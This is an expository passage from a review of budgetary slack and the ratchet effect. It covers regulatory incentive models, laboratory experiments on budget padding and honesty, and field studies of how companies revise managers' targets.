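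The regulator could try to deter small lies by adjusting first-period pay. The proof in the working-paper version, *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985), shows why this fails. Let g be the rate at which a firm's first-period profit changes as it imitates a slightly less efficient firm. To deter this imitation, the scheme must take away at least what the firm would gain later, so g must be −δ or lower. But if profit falls when a firm pretends to be slightly less efficient, it rises when the firm pretends to be slightly more efficient. The regulator would then set second-period terms that are too hard, but the firm can refuse them and lose nothing, because it would have earned no profit in that period. To deter this lie as well, g must be zero or higher. Both conditions can hold only if δ is zero.

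Some firms with different costs must therefore behave alike, which economists call pooling. Laffont and Tirole find that when the possible costs lie close together, even the regulator's best scheme involves a lot of pooling, although a regulator that dealt with the firm only once would choose a scheme that distinguishes every cost level. An allocator can thus receive nearly identical accounts from units with different needs, and comparing the accounts more carefully will not reveal the difference.

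#### When neither side knows at first

A unit can gain private information even if it has none at the start. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* models an employer and a worker who are equally unsure how hard a new job is. The employer sees the results but not the effort. If the worker slacks off, the results tend to be worse, and the employer comes to think the job is harder than the worker knows it to be. The next contract is therefore easier to meet. A department that spends 120 on work that needed only 100 creates private information in the same way, because only the department knows that the last 20 achieved nothing.

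Paying more for good results does not simply solve this problem. If the reward is large enough to stop the worker from slacking, the worker gains by overworking for one period. The employer may then decide that the job is easy and set terms that are too hard, but by then the worker can quit. In this model, the employer cannot get any moderate level of effort from the worker in the first period. A long contract that binds both sides removes the problem.

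### What weakens the ratchet effect

#### Promising to ignore past spending

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that can keep its promises offers the same terms in both periods and makes no use of what it learned in the first, so the ratchet effect disappears. Any plan with different terms in the two periods does worse than one that uses their average in both, because each extra unit of effort is harder on the manager than the last, and the same total effort is therefore more of a burden when it is split unevenly. However, efficient firms make the same profit in the second period as in the first, although the regulator by then knows that it could pay them less.

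Weaker promises can also help. Laffont and Tirole describe work by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator only has to treat the firm "fairly" in the second period, and the firm agrees to stay. Under these terms, every type of firm can reveal itself in the first period.

*Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives* (Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues, 2012) explains how such a promise would show up in a company's records. If the company gives past performance less weight, managers who met last year's target will find this year's easier to meet, and managers who missed it will find this year's harder. If the company makes full use of past performance, the chance of meeting one target does not depend on whether the manager met the last. An outsider could in principle use this difference to check whether an allocator keeps its word.

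Complete forgetting is another matter. Bojilov and colleagues call a promise never to use past data when setting goals unrealistic.

#### Impatient units

In the two-year example, it takes a reward of at least 20 + 20δ to persuade a low-need unit, and a reward above 30 would also attract high-need units. A first-year reward therefore works if δ is 0.5 or less. People who expect to move on soon have a low δ. A manager who will run a different department next year has no reason to protect this one's budget. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites work by Ickes and Samuelson on job transfers as a way to reduce the ratchet effect. For an AI agent, δ would depend on how far ahead its training counts reward.

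An impatient manager who doesn't care about next year's budget may not care about next year's repairs either. Transferring managers also wastes what they have learned about their departments.

#### Somewhere else to go

Workers with other job offers have less to fear from revealing what they can do. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* also cites a result by Kanemoto and MacLeod that the ratchet effect does not arise if the private information concerns the worker's ability rather than the job. An able worker can move to another employer, so the current one cannot push the terms down very far. Laffont and Tirole note that people in a competitive market try to prove that they are efficient, while the firm in their model may try to prove that it is inefficient. Charness and colleagues found, first in theory and then in the laboratory, that competition for workers nearly eliminates the effect.

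This remedy suits workers and contractors better than departments. The manager of an efficient hospital laboratory may get a better job because of that efficiency, but the laboratory cannot take its budget to another hospital. If the savings came from something about the laboratory itself, such as newer machines, the manager cannot take those along either. The freedom to leave can also leave the allocator worse off. In the two-year example, high-need units could exploit the reward of 38 only because they could drop out afterward.

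#### Budgets based on comparable units

Suppose ten similar departments each get a budget that follows the average spending of all ten. One department's extra dollar raises its own next budget by only a tenth as much. With λ at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, the department's later gain from that dollar falls from 82 cents to about 8. If the allocator leaves each department's own spending out of its average, the gain falls to zero. The allocator still learns when everyone's needs change, for example because prices have risen. IESE (2015) reports on a large company where targets worked best when they took into account how other employees in similar roles had done.

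Together, the ten departments still get back 82 cents for each extra dollar they spend, so they would gain by agreeing to spend freely. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* notes that workers in the old factory studies enforced norms of low output and punished anyone who broke them, which limits what an employer can learn from comparing workers. The method also needs comparable units, because a clinic with older patients than the others will run short every year through no fault of its own.

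#### A reputation to protect

An allocator that funds many units has more to lose by breaking a promise to one of them. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, model a firm with a very large number of workers, some with low costs and some with high. The firm can commit for only one period at a time. If it breaks a promise to one worker, all the others find out, and the low-cost workers who have not yet revealed their costs never reveal them.

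The best arrangement, where one is possible, gets low-cost workers to reveal their costs a few at a time. The firm keeps its promises to those who have done so because it always needs information from others who have not. A worker who reveals low costs gets several periods of high pay for heavy work, after which the firm pays only what the work costs. The firm would prefer to pay the whole reward at once, since it is tempted to break its promise while it still owes any of it. But then high-cost workers would claim the reward and leave, as in the example with the 38.

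If everyone is patient, the arrangement works only if what the firm learns from the next workers to come forward is worth more than one more period of honesty costs it. That cost consists of the rewards it still owes to earlier workers and the surplus lost by giving them so much work that the last of their output is worth less than it costs to produce. If the cost is higher, nobody reveals anything. Ekmekci and colleagues contrast this with Gerardi and Maestri's result for a single worker who deals with a firm indefinitely. If both are very patient, the worker's costs stay hidden unless high-cost workers are rare.

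A head office could imitate this by making its promises publicly and to a few departments at a time. Departments should then be able to talk to one another, because the threat depends on news of a broken promise spreading. But if the head office also bases budgets on comparable units, it has a reason to want them to talk less. A fixed list of departments causes another problem, because once the last one has revealed its needs, the head office can break its promises without losing any further information. The model avoids this by assuming a practically unlimited supply of workers.

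### What ignoring past spending costs

Suppose new software permanently lowers a department's need from 100 to 80. An allocator that ignores past spending keeps budgeting 100. If the department returns the spare 20 each year, the organization has tied up money that it could have planned to use elsewhere, but it has not wasted any. An allocator that uses the updating rule with a λ of 0.5 would lower the budget to 90 and then to 85 if the department spent only what it needed. If the department instead spends the full 100 to protect its budget, the allocator does not learn that the need has fallen, and 20 is wasted every year. Ratcheting can therefore lead to more spending than ignoring the past would.

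This comparison assumes that the department returns the money if returning it carries no penalty. If unspent money expires and the department has some minor use for it, the department may spend the 20 anyway. The allocator then loses the money and has also given up its chance of noticing that the department didn't need it.

Needs can rise as well as fall. If the department comes to need 120, an allocator that disregards past spending has to rely on the department's request, which the department has good reason to pad. Past spending is better evidence than a request when it is low, because a department can seldom spend much less than it needs, though it can easily spend more.

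In theory, allocators can sometimes do better by taking the past into account. Freixas and colleagues cite a result by Bengt Holmström that, within the Soviet bonus scheme, revising the targets generally works better than leaving them fixed. Laffont and Tirole's regulator can ignore the past because it offers a range of terms in every period, and each firm reveals its efficiency again through the terms it picks. A fixed sum of 100 for every department gives the allocator no such information. Ignoring past spending therefore does the least harm where the allocator has other ways to find out what units need, such as a choice of budgets, figures from comparable units or an audit.

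How often head office should revise a budget also depends on how quickly the department's needs change. If they hardly change, head office learns little from each new year of accounts after the first few, but the incentive to overspend returns every December. Head office would do better to fix the budget for several years. If needs change a lot from year to year, an old budget soon becomes a bad guess, and revising it more often may be worth some wasteful spending.

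## Laboratory experiments with people

The models so far assume that a unit misreports its needs, or wastes money, whenever it benefits from doing so. Slack is easier to measure in a laboratory than in company accounts, because the experimenter gives participants their private information or measures it directly. The experimenter can also change one condition at a time, such as the pay scheme, and assign people to conditions at random, so any difference between the groups has only one likely cause.

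In most of these experiments, participants play subordinates who propose their own budgets, a practice accountants call participative budgeting. The budget is often an output target rather than a sum of money. The participants are nearly always students and seldom earn more than $30 a session.

### Pay schemes and private information

S. Mark Young ran one of the earliest of these experiments in 1985. Participants helped set the target for their own production task, and Young varied whether the superior knew what a participant could produce. Risk-averse participants built more slack into their targets than less risk-averse ones. Participants whose abilities the superior knew felt more social pressure to avoid slack, which suggests that an allocator's knowledge may restrain padding even before the allocator acts on it.

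Three years later, in *Participative Budgeting*, Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) had some participants set targets under a truth-inducing pay scheme and others under a "slack-inducing" one. Slack-inducing schemes usually pay a flat salary plus a bonus for every unit above the target, so the lowest possible target pays best. Under each scheme, some superiors knew what the subordinate could produce and others did not. Slack was significantly lower under truth-inducing pay when the superior did not know, but it did not differ significantly between the schemes when the superior did.

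Truth-inducing pay therefore seems to be most useful to an allocator who knows little. A head office with good figures from a dozen similar departments may gain much less from it, although the experiment could have missed a small difference.

Hobson, Mellon and Stevens (2011), in *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, give an idea of how large the effect of pay can be. They analyzed an experiment, partly reported by Stevens in 2002, with 104 accounting students at a university in the American Midwest. The students used a code to turn two-digit numbers into letters, and every six correct letters counted as one unit of output. After two practice periods, they worked for five three-minute periods and entered a target before each one.

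Half of the students received $1.35 per period plus 5 cents for each unit above their target. The other half earned 10 cents for each unit in the target and 5 cents for each unit above it, and lost 15 cents for each unit they fell short. Under the second scheme, a student earns the most on average by choosing the median output as the target. In the last period, average slack was 41 percent of expected output in the first group and 4 percent in the second.

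The 4 percent is a good result for the truth-inducing scheme, but the conditions favored it. The students could gain only the bonus from a low target, whereas a department head can also enjoy the slack itself. The experimenters estimated expected output from the two preceding periods, so they would have slightly understated the slack of anyone who was still getting faster.

A student in the first group who cared only about money would have set a target of zero, which is 100 percent slack rather than 41 percent. Someone who could produce ten units gave up 50 cents a period by setting an honest target, and many students gave up at least part of that. They had read in the instructions that the company would like its workers to set their budgets at their forecast of production.

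### Giving up money to be honest

*Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser, 2001) studies managers' restraint in padding budgets. In the basic version of the experiment, a manager privately learns what production will cost and asks headquarters for the money. Headquarters grants any request within the possible range, and the manager keeps any money left over. In theory, every manager should ask for the maximum. Managers often asked for less, with some reporting the true cost and others exaggerating only partly. As Hobson and colleagues describe the results, participants did not lie more when they could earn more by lying.

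Evans and colleagues measured honesty as the share of the available slack that a manager leaves untouched. The score runs from 0, for a manager who requests the maximum, to 1, for one who reports the true cost. If the true cost is 4,500 and the highest possible request is 6,000, a manager who asks for 5,000 takes 500 of the 1,500 available and scores 0.67.

The partial lies are harder to explain than either extreme. A manager who never lies would report the true cost, and one with no scruples would claim the maximum. Church and colleagues interpret the scores in between as a trade-off in which managers like the money but feel worse the more they exaggerate.

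#### Slack that benefits a colleague

Church and colleagues used the same kind of request to test whether people pad more readily when somebody else benefits too. They recruited 174 undergraduates at Georgia Tech and made half of them managers and half assistants, who had no say in the request. Production cost between 4,000 and 6,000 lira, an experimental currency, with every figure equally likely. The managers made requests in six periods, and the experimenters then picked one at random and paid everyone for it.

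In an experiment by Church and colleagues, some managers kept all the slack, and others split it equally with their assistant. The researchers adjusted the exchange rate so that slack was worth the same to the manager in both cases. Managers had a base salary of $8.33 and gained 83 cents for every 100 lira of slack.

Managers who kept the slack created 975 lira of it on average and had an honesty score of about 0.19. Managers who shared it created 1,093 lira and scored about 0.10. Most managers were not very honest, and sharing made them a little less so. The difference of 118 lira was worth about $1 to the manager. It is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the direction Church and colleagues had predicted.

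The researchers think that shared slack gives managers an excuse, because a manager can see the exaggeration as a favor to a colleague. Of the 44 managers who shared the slack, 43 thought that their assistant would prefer a padded budget, compared with only 3 of the 43 who kept it.

Another possible explanation is that managers who keep all the slack may stop padding early because they are uncomfortable earning more than the assistant, a gap that widens as the request grows. To test this, Church and colleagues ran an extra group of 23 pairs in which the manager could keep either half of the slack or 80 percent of it. The managers chose 80 percent in 106 of 136 cases and padded about as much as those who had to share equally, so they do not seem to have worried much about the gap.

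Letting the assistant see both the true cost and the request made almost no difference. This does not contradict Young's finding on social pressure, because the assistants were anonymous, sat behind a screen and, unlike a superior, had no power over the manager.

#### An assistant who prefers the truth

In a second experiment, with 90 students at Georgia State University, Church and colleagues asked the assistants how much the manager should inflate the budget. Of the 45 assistants, 17 wanted no inflation, and none wanted the maximum. Some managers then saw their assistant's answer before making one budget request. The true cost was 4,743 lira, so a manager could add up to 1,257 lira of slack.

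| What the manager knew | Average slack (lira) | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wanted an honest budget | 473 | 0.62 |
| Nothing about the assistant's wishes | 939 | 0.25 |
| The assistant wanted a padded budget | 970 | 0.23 |

When managers learned that their assistant, who had no power, wanted honesty, they built in half as much slack and earned about $4 less. Learning that the assistant wanted padding changed very little, presumably because managers had already assumed it. That assumption was often wrong, judging by what the assistants wrote down, although people may claim to be more honest than they are.

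Padding in a real department often benefits the whole staff, so people there can use the same excuse. Church and colleagues warn that group bonuses, which companies use to encourage teamwork, may make budget requests less honest. Their second experiment suggests that staff who dislike padding can reduce it simply by saying so.

The two experiments also show that the level of honesty in one laboratory is a poor guide to the level elsewhere. Managers who shared the slack and knew nothing about their assistant's wishes scored 0.09 at Georgia Tech and 0.25 at Georgia State. The experiments used different students, and those at Georgia State made one request instead of six. Comparisons between groups within one experiment are more reliable.

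#### Whether honesty has a price

Church and colleagues did not have anyone play headquarters, so no fellow student lost money when a manager padded. Concern for another student's earnings therefore does not explain the honesty that remained. In other experiments, a real person loses money because of the slack, so a low request may reflect a sense of fairness as much as a dislike of lying.

Results are mixed on whether people lie more when the rewards for lying grow. Evans and colleagues found that lying did not increase with higher payoffs. *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It* reports that stronger incentive pay made participants less truthful. Honest peers made them more truthful, but this effect was smaller when the incentive was strong. Better audits had no significant effect.

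This disagreement matters because the sums in the experiments are so small. An honest manager at Georgia Tech gave up about $10. The department that asked for $120,000 when it expected to need $100,000 had $20,000 at stake, although its head could not simply keep the money. If people do become dishonest when enough money is at stake, an allocator cannot learn from experiments with such small sums how much is enough.

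### When people think padding is wrong

At the end of the coding experiment, the students rated how far they agreed that it would have been unethical to set a target well below their forecast, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. Students on slack-inducing pay, who had padded ten times as much, disapproved more, averaging 4.81 compared with 3.83 for students on truth-inducing pay.

In Hobson and colleagues' explanation, people notice a moral choice when a scheme pays them to understate their abilities, because they must choose between more money and honesty. Under truth-inducing pay, the honest target is also the profitable one, so they hardly consider the moral question. How much the superior knew about a student's output made no difference to these judgments.

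Among students on slack-inducing pay, average slack was 5.6 percent for the quarter who disapproved most strongly and 61.8 percent for the quarter who disapproved least. But the students gave their ratings after setting their targets, so some may have adjusted their principles to match what they had just done.

That objection does not apply to the personality questionnaire, which the students took beforehand. Students who scored high on traditional values or empathy were more likely to call slack unethical. The rating rose by about four points from the lowest to the highest possible score on traditional values, and by about two points across the same range on empathy. A sense of responsibility had no effect once Hobson and colleagues controlled for the other two traits.

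They suggest that truth-inducing pay may be rare because companies don't need it where staff have strong moral values and know that the company wants an honest figure. This is too optimistic as a general explanation. The most disapproving students set targets almost as honest as those set under truth-inducing pay, but an allocator cannot easily tell in advance who they are. Slack still averaged 41 percent across everyone on slack-inducing pay.

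Moral concern also depends on how the budget process works. Hobson and colleagues describe an experiment by Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) in which some participants had to state their cost as a fact and others did not. When a superior could reject the budget, requiring this statement did not reduce slack. Participants may have seen the request as an opening bid in a negotiation, where nobody expects the literal truth. The same could happen in a real budget round if everyone knows that reviewers cut whatever they receive.

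### A superior who can refuse

The ability to refuse a budget is a powerful control. Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, measured its effect in an experiment with 96 MBA students, each producer paired with a superior. The producer set an output target that the superior could see, and privately chose high or low effort.

Output was either 4 or 10 units. High effort raised the chance of 10 units from one-third to two-thirds but cost the producer 20 cents instead of 5. The producer earned 60 cents plus 5 cents for each unit above the target. The superior received 20 cents per unit of output, minus the producer's earnings. Participants played at least 40 periods and switched roles about every ten periods. They earned about $25 on average.

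In half of the sessions, the superior had to accept the target. A selfish producer would then set it at zero. In the other half, the superior could reject the target, in which case both received 50 cents for that period. A selfish producer should then set a target of 4, because with low effort that target gives the superior an expected 50 cents, the same as a rejection. This amounts to slack of one-third.

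| | Superior had to accept | Superior could reject |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, first turn as producer | 82% | 38% |
| Slack, second turn as producer | 91% | 40% |
| Low effort, first turn as producer | 68% of periods | 69% of periods |
| Low effort, second turn as producer | 67% of periods | 59% of periods |

The power to reject reduced slack by about half. Without it, slack rose as participants gained experience, and the share of producers who both padded heavily and nearly always chose low effort rose from 31 to 48 percent. Schatzberg and Stevens think participants learned partly from playing the superior, a role in which they saw how much slack others took and came to regard it as normal. They also suspect that early experiments, such as the one by Chow and colleagues, found little slack because participants had too little time to learn.

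Church and colleagues saw no trend over their six periods, but their managers never changed roles or saw another manager's request. If Schatzberg and Stevens are right, honesty could decline in an organization where people see one another's padded budgets year after year, and one-off experiments may understate the problem for an allocator.

#### Slack in return for effort

Superiors who could reject a target still allowed about 40 percent slack, more than the one-third a selfish superior would have accepted. Schatzberg and Stevens see this as an exchange in which superiors tolerate slack and producers work harder in return. Superiors who allowed more slack also expected more effort. Slack averaged 43 percent when the same two people stayed together for a series of periods and 35 percent when pairs changed every period. Producers chose low effort 58 percent of the time in the fixed pairs and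 70 percent of the time in the changing pairs.

The exchange between producers and superiors was loose because producers chose their effort before they knew whether the superior would accept the target, so they could respond only to earlier periods. Superiors also guessed the producer's effort correctly only 59 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

Schatzberg and Stevens calculate that a pair in these sessions had a combined expected pay of $1.24 per period, compared with $1.15 if both had been purely selfish. They calculated the $1.24 as if superiors accepted every target, but superiors rejected about a third, and each rejection left the pair with $1.00. If effort was similar in the rejected periods, the real average was about $1.16. The same calculation for sessions where the superior had to accept gives about $1.23.

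The power to reject halved the slack and moved money from producers to superiors, but it probably left each pair with slightly less money in total. The funding ceiling has the same drawback, so an allocator who counts only the reduction in slack will overrate this kind of control.

#### Fairness, ethics and caution

Participants who said more strongly that they wanted to share the earnings fairly created less slack, with a difference of about 15 percentage points between the lowest and highest answers. Those who thought that combining slack with low effort was unethical chose low effort less often but created no less slack. In the coding experiment, by contrast, disapproval and slack were closely related. Participants in that experiment were asked for honest targets and did not see what others did.

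The most cautious participants created about 15 percentage points more slack than the most risk-seeking, which agrees with Young's result. But caution about pay cannot fully explain the difference. Where the superior had to accept the target, a target of zero paid at least as much as any other whatever the output, so risk-seeking participants also had good reason to choose it. Where the superior could reject the target, cautious participants should have asked for less slack to avoid a refusal. The personality test may have measured something other than an attitude to money.

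### When this period's result sets the next target

In the experiments described so far, no rule based the next period's target on the last period's result, so participants could pad but had no future target to protect. Chow, Cooper and Haddad studied padding under ratcheting targets in *The Effects of Pay Schemes and Ratchets on Budgetary Slack and Performance* (1991), a multi-period experiment with different pay schemes. It addressed a question that Weitzman's analysis of the bonus scheme had left out.

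Church and colleagues list this experiment among those in which participants were far from strictly self-interested, and Schatzberg and Stevens include it among the early ones where participants may have lacked experience. Inexperience is a bigger problem with ratcheting than with padding, because the bonus from setting a low target comes at the end of the period, but the harm from producing too much becomes clear only later.

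#### Learning to hold back

In *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) studied this kind of learning in China, where many managers had dealt with planners in their careers. Participants played a game between firms and planners. In theory, productive firms should produce as little as unproductive ones so that planners can't tell them apart.

Cooper and colleagues compared students with experienced managers, ordinary pay with pay five times as high, and neutral instructions with instructions that explicitly mentioned planners and managers. In every version, participants moved toward pooling only gradually and never pooled completely. Models of the ratchet effect assume that a unit understands the game from the start, but these participants had to learn it as they played.

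Higher pay made participants play more strategically at the beginning, so most laboratory experiments, with their small stakes, may underestimate how soon people begin to hold back. The wording of the instructions hardly affected the students, but managers played more strategically when the instructions mentioned planners and managers, presumably because they recognized the situation from work. Experiments with students and abstract instructions could therefore also underestimate how quickly an experienced department head would protect a budget.

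Play developed similarly among students and managers, which gives some reason to trust the many experiments that use only students.

Honesty may also restrain the ratchet effect less than it restrains padding. A manager who requests 6,000 for work that costs 4,500 has made a false statement, but a firm can produce less than it is able to, and a department can spend its whole budget, without stating anything. People who give up money to avoid lying might not mind working a little more slowly.

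#### Competition and comparison

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a worker is holding back, because nobody else knows what the worker could have done. Charness and colleagues therefore tested the effect of competition in a laboratory game lasting more than one period, in which workers knew their own ability and firms did not. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition, but competition almost eliminated the ratchet effect, whether market conditions favored the firms or the workers.

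Competition protected workers even when jobs were scarce. Most departments, though, are like the workers without competition, who held back.

In many ratchet experiments, participants choose an output level from a list. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, gave people real work to do, so holding back meant working more slowly. Workers restricted their output when high output would raise the employer's expectations of them individually. They did so less when the employer judged the group as a whole, because one person's effort then had little influence on the new standard. The restriction returned when group members could communicate.

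This fits the theory that when budgets are based on comparable units, the units can still gain by acting together. In the laboratory, letting participants communicate was enough to bring the problem back, even though they were strangers who would soon part. Department heads who have worked together for years should find it even easier to act together.

#### From minutes to years

A laboratory session fits several budget periods into an hour or two, which could bias the results in either direction. Participants have only a few periods in which to benefit from holding back, so they have less reason to do so than a department that expects to exist for decades. But they also wait only minutes for the benefit, whereas a real manager waits a year and may have changed jobs by then.

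The ratchet experiments also deal with output, while the worry about budgets is mostly about spending. The incentive is the same in theory, but the two may feel different to the person concerned. Holding back output saves a worker effort even if the next target does not change. Spending the last of a budget on unneeded chairs takes some trouble and leaves evidence, so a department head might hesitate over it more than a worker would over slowing down. But the head can usually think of something the department could use, and spending on that looks much less like waste.

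## Surveys and records from companies

Researchers studying real companies cannot control what managers know, as experimenters can, so they either ask managers about slack or look for signs of it in budgets and results. Both methods are worse than experiments at establishing causes, but the managers have real money and careers at stake, and many have worked under the same budget process for years.

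### What managers say about padding

In the late 1960s, Schiff and Lewin studied budgeting in large companies and estimated that slack made up as much as 20 to 25 percent of a division's budgeted operating expenses. They argued that managers can best achieve their personal goals with a slack budget, so those who can influence the budget will use that influence to get one. Of the middle managers Onsi (1973) asked, 80 percent said they bargained for slack.

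Later surveys mostly score managers on a scale instead of counting those who pad their budgets. Merchant (1985) surveyed 170 manufacturing managers and found that they were more inclined to create slack when a tight budget forced them to make frequent adjustments to avoid an overrun. Dunk (1993) had 79 manufacturing managers in Sydney rate statements such as "Budgets set for my area of responsibility are safely attainable."

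In *Budgetary Slack in Ireland*, Prendergast (1999) used Dunk's statements at four companies in the west of Ireland and received usable answers from 74 of the 91 unit managers. Eighty-four percent agreed with statements that colleagues padded their budgets, but only about a quarter leaned toward agreeing when the statements were about their own cost centers. Both figures could be accurate if the managers all had the same few colleagues in mind, but Prendergast suspected that they answered less honestly about their own budgets. Interviews at a state-owned utility suggested much more slack than the managers had reported in the questionnaire.

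Shastri and Stout (2008), in *Budgeting*, analyzed answers from 720 accounting and finance managers at companies, mostly in the United States. Of these respondents, 78 percent said that managers' pay depended partly on meeting financial budget targets. When asked what made budgeting less useful, some mentioned the amount of "fluff" in budgets and blamed the reward system for it. Most, however, did not think that budgets wrongly rewarded people who were good at negotiating. Fewer than 3 percent of the people who received the questionnaire completed it, and most respondents prepare budgets for a living, so they may view budgets more favorably than other managers do.

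Libby and Lindsay (2010) surveyed medium-sized and large North American organizations on the same broad question. Most still used budgets for control and thought they were worth having. They had problems with their budgets but were adapting them rather than giving them up.

None of these surveys measures slack directly, because none includes a question about what the unit really expected. A manager who calls a budget "safely attainable" may have padded the request, but may also run an efficient department or have a generous boss. Ito (2015), in *Approaches and Questions to Measurements of Budgetary Slack*, reviews the measures in use, finds no agreement among researchers, and calls for work that quantifies slack. Until then, surveys can show that padding is common, but not how much money it involves.

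### Why studies of participation disagree

Surveys have mostly not found more slack where managers help to set their own budgets, even though participation gives them more opportunity to pad. Onsi found less slack where managers participated more, but Collins (1978) could not reproduce the result. Merchant also found less slack with more participation, as did Lal, Dunk and Smith (1996), though only in certain circumstances. Dunk found that slack was low when participation was high and superiors put great weight on the budget but knew much less than the manager. Dunk had expected participation to do the most harm where superiors had that emphasis and lack of knowledge.

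Participation in budgeting can increase slack because it gives managers influence over the figure. It can also reduce slack because managers have to explain the figure to a superior, who then learns something about what the unit needs. Which effect is larger depends on how much the superior already knows, how well they can check what the manager says, and what the manager's pay rewards. These conditions differ between companies, so studies of different companies can reach opposite results and all be right.

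Prendergast found several of these conditions in interviews with 25 managers. Survey answers from the four companies together showed no relationship between participation and slack, and the two companies whose managers had the most influence over their budgets reported the least slack. In one of those two, managers said that padding would not succeed because the finance department understood their costs too well. A manager at another company could take part in setting a cost standard but could not propose one above an outside supplier's price. That company was losing money, and its managers thought that their superiors used budget meetings to find places to cut.

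Heavy emphasis on the budget also had mixed effects. A manager whose superiors ask about every overrun has a reason to pad the budget. But a large underspend can be embarrassing too, and one manager said that "you look a Wally" if you come in 20 percent under budget. The Irish company that emphasized its budget most had the least slack, which managers attributed to thorough reviews that compared each request with last year's figures and others.

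"Participation" also means different things across the studies, since some managers can only voice an opinion about a proposed budget while others can change it. At the utility, managers who had more chance to voice an opinion reported more slack, but only 18 managers answered there and the other companies showed no such pattern. Country may also matter, as Prendergast notes that studies in Britain and Japan did not find the effects on budget behavior that American researchers had reported.

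Even a consistent correlation between participation and slack would not show that participation affects slack. A head office that suspects padding may call managers in to discuss their budgets, in which case slack leads to participation. The interviews are more useful to an allocator than the correlations, because they suggest that inviting managers into the process is fairly safe if someone reviewing their budgets understands the work.

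### The case for leaving some slack

Some companies seem to allow slack on purpose. Merchant and Manzoni (1989), in *The Achievability of Budget Targets in Profit Centers*, studied 54 profit centers at 12 companies and found that most had targets they could expect to meet in eight or nine years out of ten. Head offices had reason to prefer such targets, because they could plan around figures they would probably get and managers were under less pressure to manipulate the accounts. Under Weitzman's bonus scheme, a factory would choose a target that safe only if the penalty for a shortfall were severe.

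A buffer also helps managers who have several goals. If a warehouse manager has to keep costs down and deliver on time, a very tight cost budget encourages late deliveries. Davila and Wouters (2005) studied a company that deliberately built slack into budgets under certain conditions so that managers would not neglect other goals. Artz, Böke and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets*, cite this and later work as evidence that easier targets help people who must balance several tasks. They also cite studies in which easily achievable targets benefited creative work, or made employees more likely to see the system as fair and trust their managers.

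Spare resources can support experiments that no allocator would approve in advance. *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) tested this at two multinational companies by asking managers in 264 departments how much output would fall if their department lost 10 percent of its staff time or operating budget. A small expected drop indicated a lot of slack. Departments with moderate slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal. Too little slack leaves no room to try anything uncertain, while too much means that nobody stops the experiments that are going badly.

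The evidence on innovation comes from a single survey of each department, so successful innovation may have created some of the slack. The survey evidence also concerns organizational slack, which a manager can have without deceiving anyone. An allocator who wants experiments could fund them openly. The case for tolerating padding is stronger if the allocator would turn down good ideas or take the money back at the first sign of trouble.

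Easy targets reduce effort. Artz and colleagues followed 511 sales employees in 43 stores of a European clothing retailer from 2013 to 2018. Employees received a bonus of about 10 percent of their pay for meeting a monthly sales target. Fewer customers came in good weather and more came in bad weather, so targets became harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the employees. Toward the end of the month, employees sold the most when they could still either meet or miss the target. They made less effort when they were almost certain of the bonus or had no real chance of it.

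The firm could not keep targets in this motivating range for long. When 30 percent of the month had passed, 65 percent of targets were still neither safe nor hopeless, but by 90 percent only 23 percent were. Employees who repeatedly missed their targets tended to leave. Artz and colleagues count this as a benefit, since the more productive employees stayed, but a company that struggles to find staff might prefer easier targets to keep employees from leaving.

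### How companies revise their targets

Researchers need both targets and outcomes for several consecutive years to estimate how much of each deviation from a target a company passes on to the next target. They cannot tell from the slack in one year's budget how the allocator will use that year's result.

*Empirical Tests of Budget Ratcheting and Its Effect on Managers' Discretionary Accrual Choices* (Leone and Rock, 2002) found that a company raised its business units' budgets more after good years than it lowered them after bad ones. Under such a rule, a lucky profit helps a manager in the year it is earned but leaves a higher target after the luck has gone.

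The managers could protect themselves through accounting judgments, such as how many customers will fail to pay. A manager who expects more bad debts reports less profit. Leone and Rock found that managers used such judgments to offset temporary gains. This is a ratchet effect in the accounts, and the company may lose little or no output because of it. But head office sees a smoother and less informative record than it would if managers did not offset the gains.

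Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, found an even clearer asymmetry at a large European travel company. They analyzed 1,105 yearly observations from 376 branches between 2002 and 2006. Each branch manager negotiated a sales target with a regional director, who did not follow a formula. The next target rose by 0.96 percent for each percentage point by which a branch beat its target, but fell by only 0.33 percent for each point by which it fell short.

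Suppose a branch with a target of 100 sells 110 in one lucky year and 100 in every year after that. If nothing else affects the target, it rises to 109.6 after the lucky year, then falls to about 106.4 and 104.3 over the next two years. The branch is therefore still missing its target three years after the lucky year. A manager who foresees this may prefer to delay a few sales until the following year.

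According to a University of Waterloo summary, Arnold, Artz and Tafkov (2022) found that experienced business executives adjusted targets more for employees who had met their previous target than for those who had missed it.

#### Targets based on comparable branches

Aranda and colleagues found that regional directors at the travel company considered the sales of other branches in the region, as well as a branch's own record, when setting its next target. If a branch's old target per employee was 10 percent above the average sales of its neighbors, its next target rose by about 5 percentage points less than it otherwise would have. Easy targets rose faster. One manager at the company explained that "to talk about targets is to talk mainly about justice" and that people with the same work and resources should face the same demands.

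The comparison also changed how directors interpreted a good or bad year. When a branch beat an easy target, they added most of the gain to its next target, presumably because the branch was catching up with what others had already achieved. They added less when a branch beat a very demanding target, because the result probably reflected luck or unusual effort. For the third of branches whose targets were closest to the regional average, directors carried about 68 percent of a deviation into the next target, whether the branch had beaten its target or missed it. The asymmetry in the overall figures therefore came mainly from branches whose targets were far from the average.

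The directors based targets only partly on the results of other branches. Basing them entirely on those results would, in theory, remove the ratchet effect. The comparison reduced the target increase that followed a good year, but most of the increase remained. After Aranda and colleagues accounted for neighboring branches, beating a target by one point still raised a branch's next target by 0.73 percent on average.

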